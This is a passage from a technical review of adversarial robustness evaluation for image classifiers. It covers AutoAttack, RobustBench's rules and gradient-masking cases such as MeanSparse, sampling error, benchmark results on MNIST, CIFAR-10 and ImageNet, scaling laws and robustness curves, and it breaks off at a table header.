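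The random starting points and proposals hardly affect the result. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points. For a mid-sized network, a run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor. Weak models take less time because most of their images are misclassified early and need no further attacks.

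### The same model under two attacks

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, test a fast training method that computes each adversarial example in one step. On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, their network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The clean accuracy listed beside the PGD figure is 81.67%, while the one beside the AutoAttack figure is 79.81%. The two figures may well come from different sets of trained networks with the same design, which could account for some of the nine-point gap.

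A cleaner comparison comes from a benchmark called FastAT, whose results they reprint. It trains the same small network with each method and runs both attacks on the result. All the figures are averages over three training runs, at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT, a single-step method | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |

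The single-step method leads by about five points under 50-step PGD but trails by six under AutoAttack, so an evaluator who used only PGD would have picked the wrong method. Croce and Hein warn against judging how thorough an attack is by its number of steps, because with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps.

### Gradient masking and RobustBench's rules

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes its gradients useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Very large logits can cause it, as can sudden jumps in the model's output. Developers may introduce it unintentionally and may not notice it, because it usually shows up as a good score.

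AutoAttack copes with some masking, but no fixed set of attacks can cope with all of it. RobustBench therefore restricts which models it accepts. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- The model's gradients with respect to the input must in general be non-zero. A defence that rounds pixel values breaks this rule. The evaluator then has to use attacks without gradients, which are usually weaker, or write a smooth stand-in for the blocked step (BPDA), which is hard to standardise.
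- The model must give the same output every time it sees the same image. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and averaging them over many draws (EOT) is not always enough. The label may also change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or extremely expensive.

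Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules and come with no proof of robustness often only make gradient attacks harder. The rules also exclude some sound methods, including ones that use randomness to obtain a guarantee, so a model's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it. Croce and colleagues concede that excluding such methods could discourage research on them, and they plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

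New entries also need a public paper and usually a copy of the trained model, so the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves.

### What the two accuracy columns mean

The leaderboard gives two robust accuracies for each model. The "AutoAttack" column shows the result of the standard run. The "best known" column shows the lowest accuracy from AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation, so "best" refers to the attack. RobustBench ranks models by this second figure, and a reader who quotes a model's robust accuracy should quote it too.

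Another column shows a warning when the AutoAttack result may be unreliable. The warning appears if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks finish. Square Attack uses much less information about the model than they do, so if it finds adversarial examples that they missed, the gradients are probably misleading.

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L∞ 8/255 listed 99 models. The two columns differ by more than half a point for only four of them:

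| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Underlying model, best known | Attack that lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, smaller model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% | APGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% | APGD images made on the underlying model |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – | Square Attack with 30 restarts, plus APGD |

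This is weak evidence that the other 95 figures are right. For most of them, the "best known" figure repeats the AutoAttack result and can fall only when someone tries another attack.

k-Winners-Take-All gave the maintainers the idea for the warning. The defence keeps only the k largest values in a layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values win, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point says little about what happens a short distance away. Square Attack took more than 10 points off the accuracy that the gradient-based attacks had left. More random search lowered it again: Croce and Hein reached 8.0% on 500 images with ten restarts and 10,000 tries per restart, and RobustBench's maintainers reached 7.40% with 30 restarts. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

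The neural ODE entry takes an existing robust network and adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the original network alone. The maintainers then ran APGD on the original network and fed the resulting images to the full model. These images and the ones AutoAttack had already found together lowered the accuracy to 64.20%. The added block had only made adversarial images within the budget harder to find. The leaderboard marks this entry and k-Winners-Take-All as potentially unreliable.

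### Why the MeanSparse gain disappeared

The two MeanSparse entries carry no such warning. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a small operation to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. A layer's output consists of channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern across the image. The researchers pass the training set through the network once and record each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then, just before each activation function, they insert this rule for every value a in the channel:

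- if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, replace a with μ;
- otherwise, leave a unchanged.

The researchers use the same constant α throughout the network and choose it to raise robustness without losing much clean accuracy. Values around 0.2 worked well in their tests. If a channel's values were normally distributed, α = 0.2 would flatten about 16% of them.

They reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the right label but give an attacker something to exploit. The AutoAttack results supported this, with accuracy on the best CIFAR-10 model rising from 73.71% to 75.28%. They also reported similar gains on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

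The same rule also masks gradients. Suppose μ = 0 and ασ = 0.2. Values of 0.15 and 0.16 both become 0, so the gradient for that feature is zero there. If the attacker could push the value from 0.15 to 0.21, the output would jump from 0 to 0.21, but the attacker can't detect this from the gradient at 0.15.

Amini and colleagues knew this and said so. They ran two checks on a smaller network, both with α = 0.2:

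| | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 49.12% | 50.37% |
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% |
| Their adaptive attack | 51.56% | 53.56% |

Neither check was strong enough. Square Attack is about eight points weaker than APGD on the original network, so a network that scores better against it may still have many adversarial examples that it cannot find. The adaptive attack adds a penalty for changing features inside the flat zone, which steers the search towards features that still have gradients. It does not restore the missing gradients, so it cannot find how to move a flattened feature out of that zone.

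RobustBench's maintainers ran APGD again, replacing the flat step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The larger model's robust accuracy dropped to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the same model without the operation. The smaller model ended 2.13 points below its unmodified version. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified model. All three gains disappeared, and the operation may do slight harm because it discards some information and because the jump at the edge of the flat zone lets a tiny change in its input cause a larger change in its output.

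The case also shows a limit of the warning, which depends on Square Attack beating the gradient-based attacks. Here the gradients were worse than they should have been, but still good enough for those attacks to outperform Square Attack. A clean warning column is therefore weak reassurance when a defence contains a flat or discontinuous step.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack measures robustness on a limited number of images. If a model is robust on a share p of all images of the relevant kind, the figure from n randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

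√( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of such figures fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For the difference between two models with similar accuracy and independent errors, the margin is √2 times as wide. In percentage points:

| Test images | Standard error at p = 70% | 95% margin at p = 70% | 95% margin at p = 50% | 95% margin for a difference, both near 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | ±9.0 | ±9.8 | ±12.7 |
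| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.8 | ±3.1 | ±4.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | ±1.3 | ±1.4 | ±1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±0.9 | ±1.0 | ±1.3 |

An example in RobustBench's documentation shows how imprecise a small test can be. Croce and colleagues attack 50 CIFAR-10 images with a reduced version of AutoAttack and measure 52% accuracy for a model that scores 59.53% under the full attack on all 10,000 test images. The weaker attack should give a higher accuracy, but the standard error with 50 images is about seven points, which is enough to explain the difference.

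On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the top model's 73.71% is 2.12 points above the third-ranked model's 71.59%, more than sampling error readily explains. The next two models have 71.07% and 70.69%, and these gaps are well inside the 1.3-point margin. The 13 models ranked 38 to 50 lie within one point of each other, so their order on these 10,000 images is weak evidence of how they would rank on new ones. The ImageNet leaderboard uses 5,000 images, so leads there need to be nearer two points to exceed sampling error.

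These margins do not include the error from a weak attack, which does not shrink with more images. The neural ODE entry's accuracy was more than seven points too high even on the full test set.

### Paired comparisons

The margin for a difference assumes that the two models' errors are independent, as they would be if each model were tested on a separate set of images. But leaderboard models are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. Treating their scores as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty and can hide a real difference.

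A paired comparison uses only the images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly under attack. Let b be the number that only model A classifies correctly, and c the number that only model B does. If the models were equally robust, b and c would differ only by chance, and the standard error of b − c would be about √(b + c).

The gap of 0.61 points between MeanSparse and its underlying model is 61 images out of 10,000. If the two models disagreed on 301 images, split 181 to 120, the standard error would be about 17 images. The gap would then be 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the operation does harm. If they disagreed on 3,001 images, split 1,531 to 1,470, the standard error would be 55 images and the gap could easily be chance. The number of disagreements is probably closer to 301, because the two networks share all their trained weights, but the leaderboard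 shows only totals.

Evaluators should keep the result for each image and, when two models were tested on the same set, compare them image by image. This matters most when one model is a modified copy of the other, or when the difference in their accuracy is smaller than the margin of error in the table.

Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs. Showing that one training method beats another requires training several networks with each. Mehouachi and Jabari reprint FastAT results for 21 methods on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of the AutoAttack score over three training runs was between 0.08 and 0.62 points for 16 of the methods, but 25 points for another, whose average score was 32%.

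## The accuracies reported on the three datasets

At the usual L∞ perturbation limits, published robust accuracies have reached about 93% on MNIST, 75% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on ImageNet. The MNIST scores, though the highest, are the least informative. The CIFAR-10 figure was 44% in 2018, and most of the rise since then comes from additional training images, many of them computer-generated, and from larger networks and longer training.

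### MNIST

| Model | Norm and budget | Test | Clean | Robust | Year measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | L∞ 0.3 | AutoAttack | 98.5% | 88.5% | 2020 |
| Mądry and colleagues | L2 1.5 | several attacks | 98.5% | 35% | 2018 |
| Analysis by synthesis | L2 1.5 | several attacks | 99% | 80% | 2018 |
| Analysis by synthesis | L∞ 0.3 | several attacks | 99% | 8% | 2018 |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | L∞ 0.3 | several attacks | 99% | 77% | 2018 |
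| CROWN-IBP | L∞ 0.3 | proof | 98.2% | 93.0% | 2020 |

None of these models used training images from outside MNIST. The network that Mądry and colleagues released for their public challenge has only about 3.3 million parameters. Their own best attack left it with 89.3% accuracy, and the strongest attacks that other researchers submitted lowered that only to about 88%, a smaller drop than later attacks have caused in most published robustness figures.

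Schott and colleagues built the analysis-by-synthesis model as an alternative to adversarial training. It contains ten small image generators, one for each digit. To classify an image, the model finds the closest match each generator can produce, then returns the digit whose generator gives the best match. To make the model classify a seven as a one, an attacker has to make the seven look like something the "one" generator could produce, which usually takes a larger change than fooling an ordinary network.

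The generative model scores 80% at L2 1.5, compared with 35% for the adversarially trained network. At L∞ 0.3 the adversarially trained network scores higher, because an attacker can tint the whole background grey, a change with an L2 length of up to 8.4, and none of the generators produces grey backgrounds. Rounding the pixels first removes the tint and brings the generative model's score back to 77%. The model solves an optimisation problem for every image it classifies, so RobustBench would not accept it today.

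The last row gives a certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020), bounds how far each layer's output can move when the input changes within the budget, and trains the network on the worst case those bounds allow. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. At L∞ 8/255, its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 40 images out of 10,000. The training reduces its clean accuracy to 44.73%.

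The method has almost no such drawback on MNIST, which is partly why the dataset has become a poor test. Correct classification under attack is proven for 93% of the test images, which leaves little room for improvement. This is also well above the roughly 80% that a classifier with human judgement could score at this perturbation budget.

RobustBench, the main leaderboard, ranks models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on MNIST. Croce and Hein included MNIST models in their original AutoAttack results. Croce and colleagues describe the AutoAttack leaderboard as the starting point of RobustBench, and they now maintain only RobustBench. MNIST is still useful for checking that an attack or a proof works, because a small network trains on it in minutes.

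### CIFAR-10

The table lists the main advances at L∞ 8/255, then two results at L2 0.5. All robust accuracies are for the full 10,000 test images. The L∞ figures up to 2024 are the "best known" accuracies from RobustBench as it stood on 2 April 2026, and the 2023 L2 figure comes from a copy of its model list dated 22 May 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack themselves to get the 2025 figures, which they report in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

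| Year | Norm and budget | What was new | Network and parameters | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | L∞ 8/255 | Training against PGD | WideResNet-34-10, 46M | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | L∞ 8/255 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10, 46M | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | L∞ 8/255 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10, 36M | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
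| 2020 | L∞ 8/255 | Larger network | WideResNet-70-16, 267M | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | L∞ 8/255 | Generated images | WideResNet-70-16, 267M | 100M generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | L∞ 8/255 | Better generator | WideResNet-70-16, 267M | 50M generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | L∞ 8/255 | Size and data balanced by a scaling law | WideResNet-94-16, about 365M | 300M generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
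| 2025 | L∞ 8/255 | Vision transformer | ViT-L/2, 302M | 50M generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| 2023 | L2 0.5 | Better generator | WideResNet-70-16, 267M | 50M generated | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| 2025 | L2 0.5 | Vision transformer | ViT-L/2, 302M | 50M generated | 97.00% | 86.06% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the two numbers in its name are its depth and width. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and compares all of them with one another. A "/2" in its name means the patches are 2 × 2 pixels.

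The leaderboard's "extra data" column counts only images from outside CIFAR-10. The top model has a cross in this column, meaning no extra data, although it trained on 300 million generated images, because the image generators were trained on CIFAR-10. A note under the paper's title gives the number of generated images.

### What raised the CIFAR-10 figures

TRADES, the loss behind the first jump, is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus β times the difference between the network's predictions for the unaltered and altered images. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the two predictions close. But much of that nine-point jump could be achieved without a new loss. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, a 2020 entry, reached 53.42% with ordinary PGD training, a somewhat larger network and earlier stopping.

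Stopping early helps because adversarial training overfits badly. After a while the network keeps getting more robust on its 50,000 training images but less robust on new ones. Training on more images delays this. Two leaderboard entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) show the benefit fairly clearly, since both use the same WideResNet-70-16 design. The network trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with extra photographs reaches 65.87%.

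Researchers then replaced the photographs with generated images. They train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, on the CIFAR-10 training set and use it to produce millions of new labelled examples. The quality of these images matters a lot. In 2021, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 100 million images from an early diffusion model reached a robust accuracy of 66.10%. In 2023, the same design reached 70.69% with 50 million images from a better diffusion model and the same number of training epochs. Its clean accuracy was also four and a half points higher.

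Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images for a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, and measured its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The real images make little difference once there are 50 million generated ones. Bartoldson and colleagues found much the same with a WideResNet, which reached 71.7% under AutoAttack after training only on generated images. The PGD figures aren't comparable with the AutoAttack ones in the main table. The same transformer design scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after training for twice as long on an 80% mix.

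Larger networks also score higher, but the gains shrink as size increases. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three entries that used the same 100 million images. The network with about 11 million parameters scores 58.50%, the one with 36 million scores 63.38%, and the one with 267 million scores 66.10%. Roughly tripling the size adds 4.9 points, and a further sevenfold increase adds 2.7.

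For the transformers, training longer raised robust accuracy more than increasing model size did. At 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) reached 71.31% and ViT-L/2 (302 million) reached 72.17%, a difference within sampling error. Training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs raised its robust accuracy to 74.97%.

Wu and colleagues' model scores 1.26 points above the leaderboard's top entry. The abstract gives a gain of 3.9 points because it compares the result with the earlier 71.07%. The 2024 WideResNet was trained on six times as many generated images, and of higher quality, so the transformer design probably accounts for some of the improvement. But the 1.26-point margin is about the size of the sampling error for two independent tests, and neither group reports repeated training runs. Wu and colleagues' model was also absent from the leaderboard in April 2026, so the maintainers have not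 checked its figure.

Earlier transformers did much worse, and the best of them on the leaderboard scores 57.58%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also mattered. ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, but 94.35% with another optimiser, Lion. Switching to Lion raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimiser alone does not explain the transformer's lead.

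### The scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out how far this can go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. Write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones. An FID of zero would be a perfect match. With their quality terms rearranged, the formula is

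L(N, D, F) = A / N^α + B(1 + F)^γ / D^β + E(1 + F)^η

A, B, E and the exponents are constants fitted to the training runs, and β here is unrelated to the β in TRADES. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third stays the same however large both become, and only better images can lower it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula using 40 runs on their best generated images, then three lower-quality sets of images. The formula predicted the loss well on two sets they had held back.

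Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images processed. The usual estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D, with D counted in words or pieces of words. An image takes far more operations because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions, and because every training step includes a ten-step attack. With about 365 million parameters and 500 million images processed, the 73.71% model took an estimated 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train.

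For a fixed cost C, the loss is lowest when

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted exponents are 0.48 for the network and 0.52 for the data, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and the number of images slightly more than three times as large. A separate fit for the worst generator, which had an FID of 35.54, gave exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the data, because adding more poor images helps little.

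According to the law, earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the 2023 model's training budget to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 model, so the law is a useful guide within the range of the experiments.

The formula's long-range forecast is much less certain. With perfect generated images and unlimited compute, it levels off at a robust accuracy near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 90.46%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about 700 million times what their best model used. They estimated that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors then available.

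The ceiling depends heavily on which of three kinds of curve is fitted. Two include a constant term like E, and for one generator (FID 1.76) these give a lowest possible loss of 0.56 and 0.55. The third is a power law with no constant, and it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below both estimated minimums. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, so those runs alone can't show where the floor is.

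The better argument for a ceiling is that some attacked images no longer show the object in their label. The human study supports this, although its close agreement with the formula may be partly luck, since there were only three raters and the comparison relied on extrapolating over nearly nine orders of magnitude. The forecast also covers only WideResNets trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' transformer suggests that a different design can do better with fewer and lower-quality images, and nobody in this work has fitted the same law to transformers on CIFAR-10.

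### ImageNet

The ImageNet figures use L∞ 4/255 and AutoAttack.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Training images beyond ImageNet | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RobArch-L | 104M | none | 73.5% | 48.9% |
| 2023 | ViT-B/16 | 87M | none | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | 198M | none | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 197M | none | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 197M | none | 78.8% | 62.12%, AutoAttack only |
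| 2024 | AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 1,013M | about 1.3 billion captioned web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Small design changes can also matter. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) describes replacing the first layer of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a few ordinary convolutions. The original layer cuts the image into patches. The modified network scored 50.2%, higher than RobArch-L, although it has only 28.6 million parameters and RobArch-L has 104 million.

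In mid-2026, the MeanSparse entry had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, at 62.12% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). This figure is best treated as an upper limit, because MeanSparse lost its whole gain on both CIFAR datasets once the maintainers used an adaptive attack. Swin-L's 59.6% is a safer figure for a model trained on ImageNet alone.

Even that figure depends on the test images. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for a Swin-L trained at the same budget, measured on 1,000 validation images. On those images ConvNeXt-L scores 60.1%, also higher than in the table, and both models' clean accuracies are 0.8 points higher. The smaller sample probably contains slightly easier images. Comparing 62.3% with the leaderboard's 62.12% for the MeanSparse version would therefore make the plain network look better, when the difference could come entirely from the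 sample.

### How AdvXL reached 71%

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the training method AdvXL in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Its best model beats the plain Swin-L by 11.4 points on RobustBench's 5,000 test images, far more than sampling error could explain. It was missing from the leaderboard data that Bunzel collected.

The training images come from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web pictures. Since these pictures have no class labels, Wang and colleagues used a text encoder from CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with descriptions. The encoder, which stays fixed during training, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to turn each picture into a list close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions in the batch, while the attacker alters the picture to move its list away from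 its caption's.

Doing this at full resolution with strong attacks would have cost about 250 times as much compute as the previous best model. Wang and colleagues got it down to 12 times by splitting the training in two:

1. The network sees 5.12 billion samples, so each picture about four times on average, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and altered by a two-step attack.
2. It then trains on 38.4 million samples at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336, with a three-step attack.

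The short second stage is essential. In a test with a small transformer trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy under PGD was 39.3% after a low-resolution first stage and 52.5% after the second. Training at full resolution throughout gave 54.5%, so shrinking the images lowered accuracy by two percentage points and saved three quarters of the computation in the first stage.

Wang and colleagues increased network size, image variety and training length in stages. The table below lists robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and compute relative to the first row.

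| Network | Images added to ImageNet | First-stage samples | Compute, about | Clean | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256M | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256M | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256M | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13M | 256M | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13M | 789M | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, 13M | 789M | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
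| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400M | 2.56B | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3B | 5.12B | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H more than tripled the compute and raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. With the 13 million images of ImageNet-21K, the same change raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The second and fourth rows use the same network and the same number of training samples, but more varied images raised accuracy by 1.4 points without extra compute. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where a large network needs many different images to justify its compute. The last row changes the network, the images and the training length together, so we can't tell which contributed most.

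Wang and colleagues also attacked their final model with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. They had trained it only against L∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 70.4% under the L2 attack and 46.7% under the L1 attack, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier model. The L2 budget is smaller than the customary one, and the L1 budget is larger.

Image size affects these comparisons. The earlier model, a ConvNeXt-L, scores 56.2% with an L2 budget of 2 on 320 × 320 images, but 47.0% on 224 × 224 images, where the same budget allows a larger average change per pixel. Its L∞ accuracy differs much less, at 59.4% on the larger images and 57.7% on the smaller ones.

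### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually print clean accuracy beside robust accuracy but leave out what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel filled this in for 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. For each one, he subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of the robust model, so a negative number is a loss. The averages, in percentage points, depend a good deal on the reference:

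| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

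Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model puts them at a disadvantage. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model is CoCa, at 91.0%. Its developers trained it on billions of web images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used ImageNet alone, so much of the 17.88-point gap reflects the difference in data. Bunzel also gives a comparison meant to exclude models trained on extra data, but its best ImageNet score is still 91.0%, so it evidently includes CoCa. He acknowledges that the label he filtered by is imperfect.

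The last column comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Bunzel found an ordinary version of every robust model's architecture on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 he often had to use a related one. For WideResNet-70-16, he used the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably understates the loss. With exact matches only, the difference on CIFAR-10 is −7.92 points at L∞ (41 models) and −4.04 at L2 (9 models). The ordinary networks were also trained without generated images, so even an exact match does not isolate the effect of the attack during training.

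All these averages include old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at L∞ trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points on average, about half the overall average gap. The CROWN-IBP network with the certified accuracy has the largest gap, 54.77 points, and a mixed classifier that combines a robust network with an ordinary one has the smallest, 4.27 points.

Bunzel takes robust accuracies from the AutoAttack column, so he names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, but the corrected figure is 73.10%. For L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, he gives MeanSparse's 87.28% as the top score, but RobustBench ranks that model second, behind the one at 84.97%. The clean-accuracy gaps do not depend on these figures. Bunzel's tables are also more reliable than his chart captions, one of which puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy.

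The gap is smaller still for the two strongest results, neither of which is in his data. Wu and colleagues' transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76% on CIFAR-10, 3.74 points below the best ordinary model. AdvXL reaches 83.9% on ImageNet, 7.1 points below CoCa and slightly above the median ordinary model, at 82.6%, though AdvXL was trained on a billion extra images.

Clean errors, which a model makes even without an attack, also account for part of every model's failures under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model fails on 2,629 CIFAR-10 images under attack, and 632 of these are clean errors. For AdvXL on ImageNet, clean errors make up more than half of the failures, 16.1 of 29.0 percentage points.

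## Comparing results measured at different perturbation sizes

If one paper reports 60% robust accuracy at L∞ 4/255 and another reports 50% at 8/255, the figures do not show which model is more robust. The 60% is the share of images that the first model classifies correctly under every change of up to four brightness steps per pixel. It may misclassify some of those images at five steps and others only at thirty, so its accuracy at 8/255 could be 55% or 20%. No formula converts accuracy at one size into accuracy at the other, because the result depends on the smallest change that causes an error on each image.

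### The robustness curve

Write dᵢ for the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model misclassifies the unaltered image. The robustness curve is robust accuracy plotted against the budget:

ρ(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ dᵢ > ε ]

A curve of accuracy against maximum perturbation size starts at the clean accuracy and never rises as the size increases. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single maximum size with such curves.

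Here are invented values of dᵢ for two models on ten images, in steps of 1/255:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 22 |

Counting the images above each budget gives the two curves:

| Budget | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
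|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Model A's accuracy is 30 percentage points higher than model B's at the customary perturbation size, but slightly larger perturbations make it misclassify most of the images it got right. The two models are equally accurate at 10/255, and at 12/255 model B is ahead by 40 points.

Real models do this too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small CIFAR-10 networks trained by four robust methods. Converted from error rates, their results are:

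| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss, from a provable defence | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, so it could look best or worst depending on which size a paper reports.

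Testing at a few more budgets does not rule out a different ranking at other budgets. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists with no budgets in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. The proof places points on a line at chosen distances from two thresholds, so it shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common. They also counted the budgets in 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve papers gave results for only one budget, and five examined a wide range.

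A curve can also show that a model is overfitted to the perturbation budget used in training. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found curves that bend near 0.1, the training budget. They suggest that training may have left the images only slightly farther than that from the model's decision boundary.

### One model at several budgets, or several models

Some published tables have a column for each budget but do not show a robustness curve, because each column belongs to a different network. The CIFAR-10 results in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) are an example. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three training runs of a ResNet-18.

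| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
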